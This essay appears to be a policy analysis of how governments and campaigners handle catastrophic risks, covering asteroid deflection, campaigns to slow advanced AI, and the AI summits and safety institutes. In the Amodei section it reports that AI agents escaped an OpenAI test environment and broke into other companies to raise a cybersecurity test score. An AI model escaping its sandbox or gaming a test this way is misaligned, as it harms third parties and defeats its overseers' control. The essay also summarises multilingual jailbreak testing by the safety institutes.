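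IAWN sent the notice on 29 January 2025, when the chance of impact was 1.3 per cent, and the UN space office passed it on to every member state. No earlier asteroid had met the criteria for a notice, according to *Protecting Earth from the asteroid impact hazard* (Kofler, 2026). Astronomers estimated that this one was 40 to 90 metres across. The possible impact sites lay in a band from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic, Africa and the Arabian Sea to South Asia.

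SMPAG met on 31 January and again on 5 February, when the chance of impact was 1.6 per cent. It decided that it was too early to recommend missions, which was sensible because telescopes could follow the asteroid until April and each night's measurements improved the forecast at very little cost. The chance peaked at 3.1 per cent, well below the 10 per cent at which preparations on the ground would have begun. It fell below 1 per cent by 21 February and reached 0.004 per cent on 24 February. IAWN then told governments that the asteroid posed no significant danger for the next century.

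### Why the odds rose before they fell

The asteroid's path did not change during those weeks. Astronomers who have followed an asteroid for only a short time can say no more than that it will pass somewhere along a very long line. Suppose the line is 1,000,000 km long, every point on it is equally likely, and Earth, which is about 13,000 km wide, sits somewhere on it. The chance of an impact is 13,000 divided by 1,000,000, or 1.3 per cent. Better measurements then shorten the line to 420,000 km. If Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1 per cent. When the line becomes so short that Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to almost zero. (These lengths are invented to match the published odds, and real calculations treat some points as likelier than others.)

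A rise from 1.3 to 3.1 per cent is common even when the asteroid is going to miss. If the estimates are accurate, 1.3 per cent of asteroids with a 1.3 per cent chance of impact will hit Earth. If the estimates also move in small steps, each asteroid that hits must first pass through 3.1 per cent, and 3.1 per cent of those that reach that level will hit. So about 42 per cent of the asteroids that start at 1.3 per cent (1.3 divided by 3.1) should reach 3.1 per cent at some point, and nearly all of those will miss.

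In December 2004, the estimated chance of the asteroid Apophis hitting Earth in 2029 rose to 2.7 per cent before more observations ruled out an impact that year. Radar measurements in March 2021 ruled out the remaining possible impacts, including one in 2068. Apophis should pass about 32,000 km from Earth on 13 April 2029.

After astronomers ruled out an impact on Earth by asteroid 2024 YR4, they still put the chance of it hitting the Moon at 4.3 per cent. By then it was too faint for every telescope except the James Webb Space Telescope, which had two brief opportunities to see it in February 2026. BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Phew! 'City killer' asteroid won't hit our Moon after all* credits ESA's Gaia mission, which had mapped about two billion stars, with making those sightings possible. The new measurements ruled out a lunar impact, and NASA (2026) now expects the asteroid to pass 21,200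 km above the Moon's surface. According to IAWN's *Summary* (2026), its steering committee concluded in February that a threat to the Moon needs no formal alert, although a threat to people there might.

### What DART achieved

In September 2022 NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid 151 metres across that circles a larger one called Didymos. Neither threatened Earth. Dimorphos made a good target because telescopes could time its orbit before and after the crash. The orbit had taken just under 12 hours, and the crash shortened it by about 33 minutes. NASA had set a change of 73 seconds as the minimum for success. Rock flying off the surface added to the push, much as exhaust pushes a rocket.

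ESA's Hera spacecraft reached the asteroids Didymos and Dimorphos in November 2026. Its first images showed that a crater the size of a stadium had flattened one face of Dimorphos, while other areas looked the same as before. Hera's closer measurements should help engineers predict how other asteroids would respond to an impact.

Torbet (2026), in *The weird, high-stakes plan to save Earth from a world-ending asteroid*, writes that with enough time a push as small as DART's could deflect a very large asteroid, but the arithmetic is less encouraging. DART changed the speed of Dimorphos by about 2.7 millimetres per second. A change in speed displaces an asteroid orbiting the Sun by very roughly three times that change multiplied by the time elapsed. The table applies this formula to the same spacecraft hitting asteroids of similar material ten years before they were due to reach Earth.

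| Diameter | Change in speed | Displacement after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 43 mm per second | 41,000 km |
| 151 m | 2.7 mm per second | 2,600 km |
| 1 km | 0.009 mm per second | 9 km |

An asteroid heading for the centre of the Earth has to move by at least 6,400 km to miss. A spacecraft like DART could have moved 2024 YR4, which the Webb telescope later measured at about 60 metres, far enough, provided the impact did not break it into dangerous pieces. The same spacecraft could not have moved an asteroid a kilometre across far enough, and the asteroids that could cause human extinction are larger still. Deflecting one of those would take far more powerful spacecraft or, more probably, nuclear explosives.

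### Why this problem is easier

Asteroid deflection is a standard example of a best-shot problem, and the United States was rich enough to pay for most of DART without waiting for others. China also joined SMPAG, and it aims to crash its own spacecraft into an asteroid by 2030, according to Global Times' *Top Chinese scientist calls for global cooperation in near Earth asteroid defense*. Rivalry does less harm here than in an arms race, because a second country able to deflect asteroids gives everyone a backup.

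Governments can check an asteroid threat for themselves. Nuclear inspectors need permission to enter a plant, but any country with a good enough telescope can measure an asteroid's position, and the orbit centres all work from shared data. No industry profits from asteroid impacts and no army relies on them, so a warning exposes no trade secrets and removing the danger eliminates no jobs.

Governments have also had to do little to cooperate so far. The response to 2024 YR4 required them to share measurements and attend meetings, and the danger disappeared before anybody had to pay for a mission or decide where to push the asteroid. SMPAG rehearses those later stages with invented asteroids. *Overall results of the SMPAG work package on mission scenarios definition* (Cano, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that might have hit Earth on 24 April 2041. Its chance of impact rose from 1.6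 to 10 per cent during the first part of the exercise.

Relying on one strong provider leaves everyone else dependent on its budget. NASA coordinates IAWN and funded the survey that found 2024 YR4. ESA's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026) shows that NASA also owns most of the few antennas that have ever tracked near-Earth asteroids by radar. The most productive antenna, at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, stopped working in 2020, and NASA's largest dish at Goldstone in California was under maintenance in November 2026. If Congress cut this work, other countries would need years to replace it.

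### Who bears the risk of a failed deflection

A push that is too weak can move an asteroid's point of impact to another country. If the asteroid 2024 YR4 had been heading for the middle of the Atlantic, changing its speed would have shifted the impact point along the band of possible sites, towards either Africa or South America, until the asteroid missed Earth. If the push had been too weak, the asteroid might have hit a city that had been in no danger. People there could reasonably have preferred to let it fall into the sea. If it had been heading for a city in India, the Indian government would have wanted an attempt, and the countries further along the band would have shared the risk.

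SMPAG has not decided how to make such a choice. In October 2025 its report on the consequences of failed missions was still a draft, according to the *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025). Work on where to aim a deflection had produced only one-page updates, and members were still collecting literature on using nuclear explosives. The 1963 test ban treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in space, so its parties would have to find a way around it or break it. Some countries at risk would also have no seat in the group, because members must be able to contribute to space missions.

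Compensation is just as uncertain. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a spacecraft must pay for damage the craft does on the ground, but the text does not mention asteroids that a spacecraft has redirected. A government might therefore hesitate to help for fear of having to pay for damage. SMPAG's legal working group is studying liability and whether states have a duty to act.

### Asteroids as weapons

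The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued in *Dangers of Asteroid Deflection* (1994) that anyone who could reliably push an asteroid away from Earth could also push a harmless one towards it. Many more asteroids pass near Earth than hit it, so there would be many to choose from. Given the record of twentieth-century dictators, they thought misuse might be a greater danger than natural impacts. They wanted astronomers to keep searching for asteroids, but governments to put off building a deflection system until they needed one.

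Bostrom estimates that an asteroid at least a kilometre across hits Earth about once every 500,000 years, which implies a chance of one in 5,000 per century. Building a deflection system that could move asteroids of that size would increase the danger if the chance of someone turning it into a weapon were higher than that.

Misuse would be difficult, however, because steering an asteroid onto a target is harder than making it miss Earth in whichever direction is easiest. The attack would also take years, during which astronomers could notice the new orbit and other countries could push the asteroid back. A government with nuclear missiles already has a much faster weapon. These are convincing reasons to doubt ordinary military use, but they are less convincing for a ruler who did not care who died. DART adds little to the danger of misuse, because it could barely move a large asteroid. The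 danger would become serious if governments built a permanent system of nuclear interceptors. Delay also adds little risk for the largest asteroids, since astronomers know nearly all of them and expect decades of warning. Delay would be riskier for comets from the outer solar system, which can arrive with much less notice.

### No such trigger for the climate

In the Global Challenges Foundation's *A system under stress*, Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape (2026) use asteroids to criticise how governments treat climate tipping points. They note that a 1 per cent chance of an asteroid impact sets off a coordinated international response. No comparable mechanism exists for the collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north, although they consider that risk far higher and its consequences just as catastrophic.

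They are right about the missing trigger, but the comparison overstates what the asteroid system does. A one per cent chance of impact sets off a notice and some meetings, and 2024 YR4 could have destroyed a city at worst. Several centres can also calculate an asteroid's arrival date and probability of impact from the same laws of motion, but climate scientists disagree about how much warming would shut down the Atlantic currents. Preventing a shutdown also means cutting emissions around the world, at the expense of people who earn their living from fossil fuels.

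A trigger that only issued warnings would be much easier to create than one that required emission cuts. Governments could choose several research centres to estimate the chance that the ocean currents will collapse, and agree that if the estimates passed a set figure, the UN would notify every state and a standing group would start planning. This would be a version of Rhodes and Kemp's tail risk treaty without the binding promises. The hardest part would be getting the centres to agree. IAWN waited for three matching calculations before it issued its notice, and climate models might not produce three matching answers until the currents were already failing.

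## Campaigns to slow or prohibit advanced AI

Unlike astronomers who warn of an asteroid, campaigners against advanced AI want governments to make some of the world's richest companies delay or abandon their most important product. Since 2023 they have published open letters, marched past company offices and briefed hundreds of legislators. They disagree about how much to ask for and whether the companies are partners or opponents.

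### From a pause to preparing for one

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They wanted companies to develop powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" (quoted in Longterm Wiki). No leading laboratory stopped. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched his own AI company four months later.

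In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed the earlier letter calling for a pause in AI development, but they signed this statement, which did not require them to do anything.

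| Text | Demand | Conditions | Signatories | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | More than 30,000, including Musk | No leading laboratory stopped |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | None | Hundreds of researchers and executives | Campaigners still quote it to legislators |
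| Red lines call, September 2025 | An international agreement on things AI must never do | By the end of 2026 | More than 200 public figures at launch | No agreement by early December 2026 |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A prohibition on developing superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | More than 50,000 that autumn | No government has imposed one |
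| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | US support for international tools to control the pace of automated AI development | None | 1,134 employees of AI companies at launch | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it; President Trump rejected a slowdown |

The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 is harder to compare with these. Conservative, progressive and civil society groups issued it as a set of shared principles to define the goals of a wider "pro-human" movement.

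The Future of Life Institute's demands grew stronger over time, from a six-month pause to a prohibition with no fixed end. Pacing the Frontier asked only for the means to slow down later, because its organisers wanted the signatures of people who build AI.

### What vague wording gains and loses

The signatories of the superintelligence statement include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Evangelical leaders and Prince Harry also signed, as did Beatrice Fihn, who led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons when it won the Nobel Peace Prize. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

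People this different could agree on the statement partly because it leaves hard questions open. It does not specify who would decide whether scientists have reached a consensus, or how much public support is enough. A few sceptical scientists might keep the prohibition in place forever, or a friendly panel might lift it within a year. Supporters also describe the proposal in different ways. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release that the Future of Life Institute's website dates five months after the launch, quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that experts want to ban superintelligence. In the same release, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

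Tegmark also claimed that 95 per cent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have got this figure from a poll in which 5 per cent supported the present, unregulated development of AI. The other 95 per cent probably include people who were undecided or wanted only light rules. A better measure from the same poll is the 64 per cent who thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

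The employees behind Pacing the Frontier were more cautious. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" and asked the US government to support international work on the tools for doing so. They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. Akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the launch-day list, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. By one count, which uses LinkedIn for staff numbers, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees signed on the first day, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Many of the most senior people signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

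Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised the statement clause by clause. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2 to 20 per cent chance of destroying civilisation or one above 90 per cent. If engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, he argued, they would close it at once, not begin by remarking that it could improve people's commutes. He also thought the phrase "address emerging risks" would mislead the public, because newspaper readers would think of AI programs that break into other companies' computers, while some signatories were thinking of machines that displace humanity.

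In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi agrees that the ambiguity is deliberate and defends it, arguing that the organisers went as far as they could without losing the signatures that made the statement important. That is a good defence of a first step, since each employee could now see that more than a thousand others were worried. But the signatories never specified what evidence would justify slowing down or who would judge it, whereas the asteroid network settled both questions years before it needed the answers.

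### Marches and briefings

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to Longterm Wiki. It now has groups in more than 15 countries and spent less than $600,000 in its first three years. Its volunteers write to their representatives, give talks and hold marches. They demand a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, eventually under a binding treaty.

In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, PauseAI organisers da Rui and Fournes treat the pause as a means to AI safety and would support a better one if somebody found it. They chose it partly because a movement needs one clear demand. They argue that a legislator may accept everything an expert tells her and still do nothing, because the industry raises the subject with her and voters never do. At a conference they held in the European Parliament in February 2026, Belgian MEP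 Saskia Bricmont said that she agreed with them but needed more public support.

ControlAI, which wants to prevent superintelligence, relies mainly on paid staff who brief legislators one at a time and then ask each to sign a public statement. In Britain, about three advisers began this work in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. By 5 May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures, 93 from the two houses at Westminster and 32 from the devolved legislatures. About half of the meetings with legislators who had not already supported the cause led to a signature.

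Each group also uses the other's methods. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which led to an estimated five to ten signatures. PauseAI US, a separate organisation, arranged meetings with congressional staff for at least 60 volunteers during a conference in Washington.

These figures make briefings look much more effective than emailing, since it took at least 1,000 emails to win one signature. But emails cost ControlAI very little, and a signature is a small favour compared with a vote against one's own party, which is what Da Rui and Fournes are trying to influence. The best argument for relying on briefings is that a small staff can keep its message precise, whereas a mass movement attracts people with other grievances and may drift. Da Rui and Fournes accept that danger, and see ControlAI as a partner that drafts and explains policies while PauseAI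 builds public support for them.

PauseAI and ControlAI still seek money from the same few donors. In 2026 da Rui and Fournes warned that PauseAI would run out of money in October, while supporters of ControlAI published a study that recommended more funding for ControlAI.

### An evaluation written for donors

That study, by lgonza and a co-author, compares ControlAI's British campaign with eight others. It records how many people each campaign signed up, how long this took and how many staff worked on it. It also rates how much each campaign asked of its signatories and how new its cause was. The monthly rates below come from dividing the study's figures.

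| Campaign | What people signed up to | Number | Time | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules on the most powerful AI | 125 legislators | 16 months | 7.8 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 3.7 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Broad environmental principles | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 0.7 |
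| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Letters against net zero policies | About 50 | 3 years | 1.4 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | A pledge for local councillors | 1,152 councillors | 2 months | 576 |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | A pledge for voters | 223,737 voters | 12 months | Not comparable |
| Results UK | Membership of parliamentary groups | 375 | 40 years | 0.8 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | A parliamentary motion for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 |

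lgonza and the co-author conclude that ControlAI recruited legislators at or near the fastest rate in the group, and with fewer advantages. The Big Ask was faster, but it had between 10 and 20 people working on Parliament and the backing of more than 100 organisations, and MPs can sign a motion at almost no cost. ControlAI's cause was also much less familiar. When it started, only one sitting legislator anywhere in the world had signed a statement on extinction from AI.

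ControlAI's result looks less impressive when only MPs are counted. About half of its 93 signatories at Westminster sit in the House of Lords, so it recruited roughly three MPs a month. Zero Hour, with one or two parliamentary staff and many volunteers, recruited 192 MPs in five and a half years, which is also about three a month. Long campaigns tend to have lower averages because they win over the easiest supporters first, so ControlAI's rate may fall too.

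The study has other limits. Its authors disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and that ControlAI commented on a draft. They also chose the comparison campaigns and rated their difficulty themselves. They rate ControlAI's request as demanding, but its statement only urges the government to keep its promise of binding regulation, so a legislator could sign it without wanting to prohibit superintelligence.

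Most importantly, signatures do not change the law by themselves. The Big Ask helped to produce the Climate Change Act of 2008, and the People's Pledge contributed to the vote on leaving the EU, while ControlAI's supporters had obtained two debates in the House of Lords and proposed an amendment to a bill. The study nevertheless recommends ControlAI to donors as one of the most cost-effective ways to prevent extinction, although it does not compare the campaigns' costs or estimate how far a signature reduces the danger. Its evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a few capable people can persuade many British legislators to take the subject seriously in public.

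It also reports that British ministers held at least 530 meetings with the AI industry and its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

### Present harms and extinction

Some critics of AI companies think that talk of extinction helps the companies. Timnit Gebru and three other researchers, who had together written the paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", made this argument against the pause letter in 2023. They wanted regulators to deal with harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's writing and art without permission. They thought warnings about all-powerful machines distracted from those harms and exaggerated what the products could do.

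Campaigners against extinction reply that society can correct many harms after they appear, but not extinction. They also doubt that rules on pay or copyright would prevent a company from losing control of a very capable system. The evidence on distraction favours them so far. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found that reading about existential risk from AI did not make participants less worried about AI's immediate harms. However, the experiments covered only public opinion, and legislators' time and donors' money are more limited than public concern.

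In February 2026, PauseAI's British group and Pull the Plug, a new group that focuses on AI's existing harms, jointly led a march past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies at King's Cross in London. About 300 people took part, with the two groups equally represented, and the organisers called it the largest protest yet about the risks of AI.

The march was an easy test of cooperation because the groups had to agree on a date, a route and a common opponent, but not on why the companies were dangerous. A joint bill would be harder, since a law that protected artists would not stop anyone from training a superintelligent system, nor would a ban on superintelligence protect artists. The two causes overlap more on liability, since a company that had to pay for the damage its systems caused would have a reason to avoid both kinds of harm. PauseAI UK has since begun to build a coalition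 for a liability bill.

Low turnout also limits these campaigns. The organisers estimate that attendance at their protests has doubled roughly every seven months, but even if that continued, they would not draw a million people until late 2032. They expect a serious accident to attract protesters much faster, and want an organisation ready when it happens. Such an accident would also attract angrier groups, and da Rui and Fournes have ruled out alliances with anyone they expect to encourage violence.

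### Who can speak for future generations

Many of these campaigners also want to protect people who do not exist yet. *Existential Advocacy*, published in 2024 by the American law professor Bliss, is the first empirical study of the movement's lawyers. Bliss spent five months observing 59 online meetings of the Legal Priorities Project, an international research group, and interviewed 53 people there and in similar organisations. He gradually moved from observing the group to joining its discussions of strategy, and he acknowledges that his good relations with its members probably influenced some of his interpretations. The study is therefore more useful for understanding how these lawyers reason than for judging whether their work succeeds.

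A lawyer can normally ask a client what to do, and a civil rights lawyer can at least consult the community, but future people cannot give instructions or complain. Some of the lawyers Bliss met therefore denied that they "represent" future generations. Others assumed that people in any century would want to survive, have their basic needs met, and not have their ancestors make irreversible choices for them.

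One interviewee thought it might be "almost irresponsible" to follow the values of people alive today, because those people neglect unlikely dangers and distant descendants. Most of the others wanted to be accountable to living people as well. They worried that advocates whose constituents can never object could easily mistake their own preferences for a duty. As a check, some compared the price of an event with the $5,000 or so that could save a child from a preventable disease.

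The lawyers' assumptions are reasonable and support preventing extinction, but they are much less useful for choosing a policy. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases, and Soares expects it to kill everyone unless people stop developing it, so both could claim to be acting in the interest of future generations.

People alive today have not given a clear mandate either. Bliss heard that some diplomats from poorer countries resist proposals about existential risk because the proposals come from rich countries and divert attention from present problems. One member of the group taught an 11-week course to about 60 law students in Nairobi. Some of them at first found concern for the distant future "almost ridiculous", but in a survey at the end they rated it the most important cause. The teacher ran the survey himself, so the students probably knew which answer he hoped for.

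### Amodei's call for a slower pace

In July 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a closed test environment at OpenAI. They broke into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause training.

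On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for an industry-wide slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, citing the break-in and early signs that AI was speeding up its own development. He did not think the signatories of the 2023 letter had been right at the time, because models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent. Alberto summarises Amodei's plan in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. AI companies would first admit independent evaluators, then companies in democratic countries would coordinate their pace, and eventually China would join.

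Other executives supported Amodei, but not all on the same terms. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Altman also promised to admit evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right". Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent evaluators but did not want a handful of companies to control the technology. David Sacks, a technology investor, questioned Amodei's motives.

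If the executives mean what they say, the companies face an assurance problem rather than the prisoner's dilemma Axios describes. The evaluators could then be enough, because they would let each company see what the others were doing. In a true prisoner's dilemma, the companies would also need penalties. We can't tell which problem they face from the executives' endorsement of the plan, since executives who planned to race would have every reason to endorse it too.

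Karpf (2026) thinks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that competition for customers and investors will produce the worst outcomes unless governments regulate it. He points out that when Amodei proposed to slow the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Campaigners who distrust the companies also cite a 2024 Californian bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and undergo audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. These campaigners argue that moderation gains nothing if the companies would not accept such a modest law. PauseAI US does not work with the companies because it fears coming under their influence.

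The case for working with the companies is that they control the information. Outsiders can inspect a model only if the developer consents or a law compels it, and employees can recognise dangerous work much earlier than a regulator can. The companies also differ in their response to regulation. Anthropic, for example, gave the Californian bill cautious support after amendments. Campaigners can accept a company's help with inspections without letting it decide when to stop, although that gets harder if they depend on the company for money or access.

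Campaigners had objected to Anthropic's position before September. When Amodei published an essay on AI policy in June, *Alex Amadori's Shortform* replied that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI and not just its release, a view common at ControlAI, where Amadori works. The July break-in supports this view, since OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test.

In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei wrote that a complete pause was neither feasible nor desirable. He wanted to keep authoritarian states from building AI first and believed that companies could build it safely. He argued that a slower pace would preserve most of the benefits and that a few companies could begin without a treaty. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the danger very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over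 China. If the safety work needs five years and the lead is one year, American companies could slow down alone for at most a year before China caught up. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

People who want to prohibit superintelligence can reply to both that their demand requires less sacrifice, because companies could still make medical tools and other specialised systems. This is probably the best way to win over people who like AI but fear where it is going. But companies build general systems that improve at many tasks at once, and nobody knows in advance at what point they should stop improving them. Biologists have a similar problem in deciding how much work on mirror molecules to allow.

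Others see little reason to slow down. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) disputes the idea that software able to improve itself will become an all-powerful, autonomous system. If that is right, a pause would delay useful products for no benefit. The July incident weakens the argument that loss of control is purely hypothetical, but it does not settle the question, because agents can break into a company without being able to improve themselves indefinitely. Accelerationist transhumanists go further and regard any delay as harmful.

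### What has changed in policy

Executives who ignored the pause letter in 2023 now say that AI may be advancing too fast, and British legislators have signed a warning about extinction. None of these statements has yet led a government to limit how fast companies develop AI. Trump responded to Amodei's essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto reports that China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

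Campaigners may have influenced Google DeepMind. In August 2025 more than 60 British politicians signed a letter, organised with PauseAI UK, accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments. It had not given the government's AI Security Institute access to a new model before releasing it. A few months later, it gave the institute early access to its next major model. PauseAI UK sees a connection, but the timing is the only evidence, and press coverage or the institute's own requests may have mattered more.

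OpenAI's pause in training lasted a little more than two weeks and followed the break-in, not a petition. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to admit evaluators, but these promises are voluntary and either company could withdraw its own. The amendment that ControlAI helped to draft would have legal force, letting a British minister order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres in an emergency. However, the House of Commons had not considered it by May 2026, and it would not slow AI development in normal times.

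Several American states have passed laws on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. On 4 September 2026, the chief sponsors of three of these laws urged AI companies to coordinate the pace of development, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They called such coordination "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". Five weeks earlier, employees of the same companies had asked the government for help because no company could slow down alone. Amodei wants the government to exempt any joint slowdown from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, but state legislators cannot waive the federal rules.

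## The AI summits, the safety institutes and the UN panel

Governments have discussed advanced AI at four large summits since November 2023, usually with the companies that build it attending. They have also set up a network of testing institutes, commissioned an international scientific report, and created a panel and a yearly dialogue at the UN. None of these bodies can order a company to stop. Their participants can share evidence and collect promises, which helps with an assurance problem but much less with a prisoner's dilemma.

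### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited China despite objections from members of his own party. American and Chinese officials both signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the second day a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should test new models before and after release.

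| Summit | Who signed the main text | Who refused | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No country that attended | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Severe risks, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and Britain | Investment, jobs, energy and access |
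| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations at first, including the United States, Britain and China | No major AI power | Economic development and access |

In Seoul, ministers agreed to work out when a model's risks become severe enough to need special safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for Paris. They had produced no common thresholds by then. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and President Macron used it to announce €109 billion of mostly private investment. US Vice-President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned Europeans against heavy regulation. The United States did not sign the final statement. Britain declined to sign for a different reason, complaining that the text was vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

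India's AI Impact Summit was the first of the series in a developing country and by far the largest. The Indian technology minister said it drew more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges. The United States signed the summit's declaration, which was voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. The head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

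The summits moved away from catastrophic risk for several reasons. Each host chose the agenda, and France and India both wanted to attract investment. The American government changed in January 2025. The guest list also grew, and most of the newcomers have no frontier AI companies to restrain. A government whose citizens can barely use AI has little reason to attend a meeting about the dangers of systems built elsewhere, so a wider summit was likely to spend more time on access. As a result, the leaders' meetings stopped working on the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul.

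### What companies did after Seoul

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Samsung and the Chinese firm Zhipu, made their own promises in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a policy before the Paris summit explaining which risks it would consider intolerable, how it would test for them and what it would do if a model came too close to posing them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below its own threshold.

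*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a December 2025 report by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, lists 12 companies with such policies. Ten were among the original 16, and the other two joined later. Samsung, Zhipu and the French company Mistral were not on the list. Most of the leading American developers had therefore kept their promise, at least on paper.

It is harder to tell whether developers keep to their policies. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) notes that developers set their own thresholds and that nobody outside checks them against a common standard. A threshold can still have an effect. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected organisations after the model found many unknown flaws in widely used software, including one that had been in a security-focused operating system for 27 years. Google DeepMind,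 however, released a model in 2025 before British government testers had access to it.

The promise to stop has weakened as well. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The policy therefore lets Anthropic continue without adequate safeguards when a rival is close, which is when a company has the most reason to cut corners.

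Legislators have since made part of the Seoul promise compulsory. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks. These laws also cover firms that did not sign in Seoul, but they largely let companies choose their own risk thresholds.

### Testing together

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. These government teams test advanced models, often before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies that develop them. An international network of the institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member.

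The network of safety institutes exists mainly to make test results comparable. If two institutes test the same model with different questions and scoring rules, a company can quote whichever result it prefers. Members therefore share methods and try them out together.

In early 2025, Singapore's institute led a joint exercise on whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. Institutes from nine members took part, but the United States did not. They tested two models that anyone can download, in ten languages including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. Testers translated more than 6,000 prompts. Some tried to get the models to reveal private information, breach copyright, or help with violent or non-violent crime. Others used "jailbreaks", tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Human reviewers and another AI model then judged the answers.

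The safeguards varied with the kind of harm and tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. They were particularly weak against jailbreaks. The AI judge was less reliable in some languages than in others, so the institutes recommended that people check its verdicts. They also found that a literal translation could spoil a test, because a request that sounds natural in one country may make no sense in another. The UN panel likewise reports that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data.

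Some of the differences between languages may be due to chance. If the testers had spread 6,000 prompts evenly over nine translated languages and five kinds of harm, each combination would have had about 130 prompts. If a model gave safe answers to 80 per cent of them, its true rate might be anywhere from about 73 to 87 per cent. The exercise is therefore better evidence about how to test models than about how they rank.

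The exercise also avoided the hardest problem, which is getting access to unreleased models, because it used models that were free to download. An institute usually has to ask a company for that access, whereas a nuclear inspector has a legal right to enter a declared plant. In another exercise, on AI agents that might leak data, commit fraud or attack computers, the institutes again focused more on the methods than the scores.

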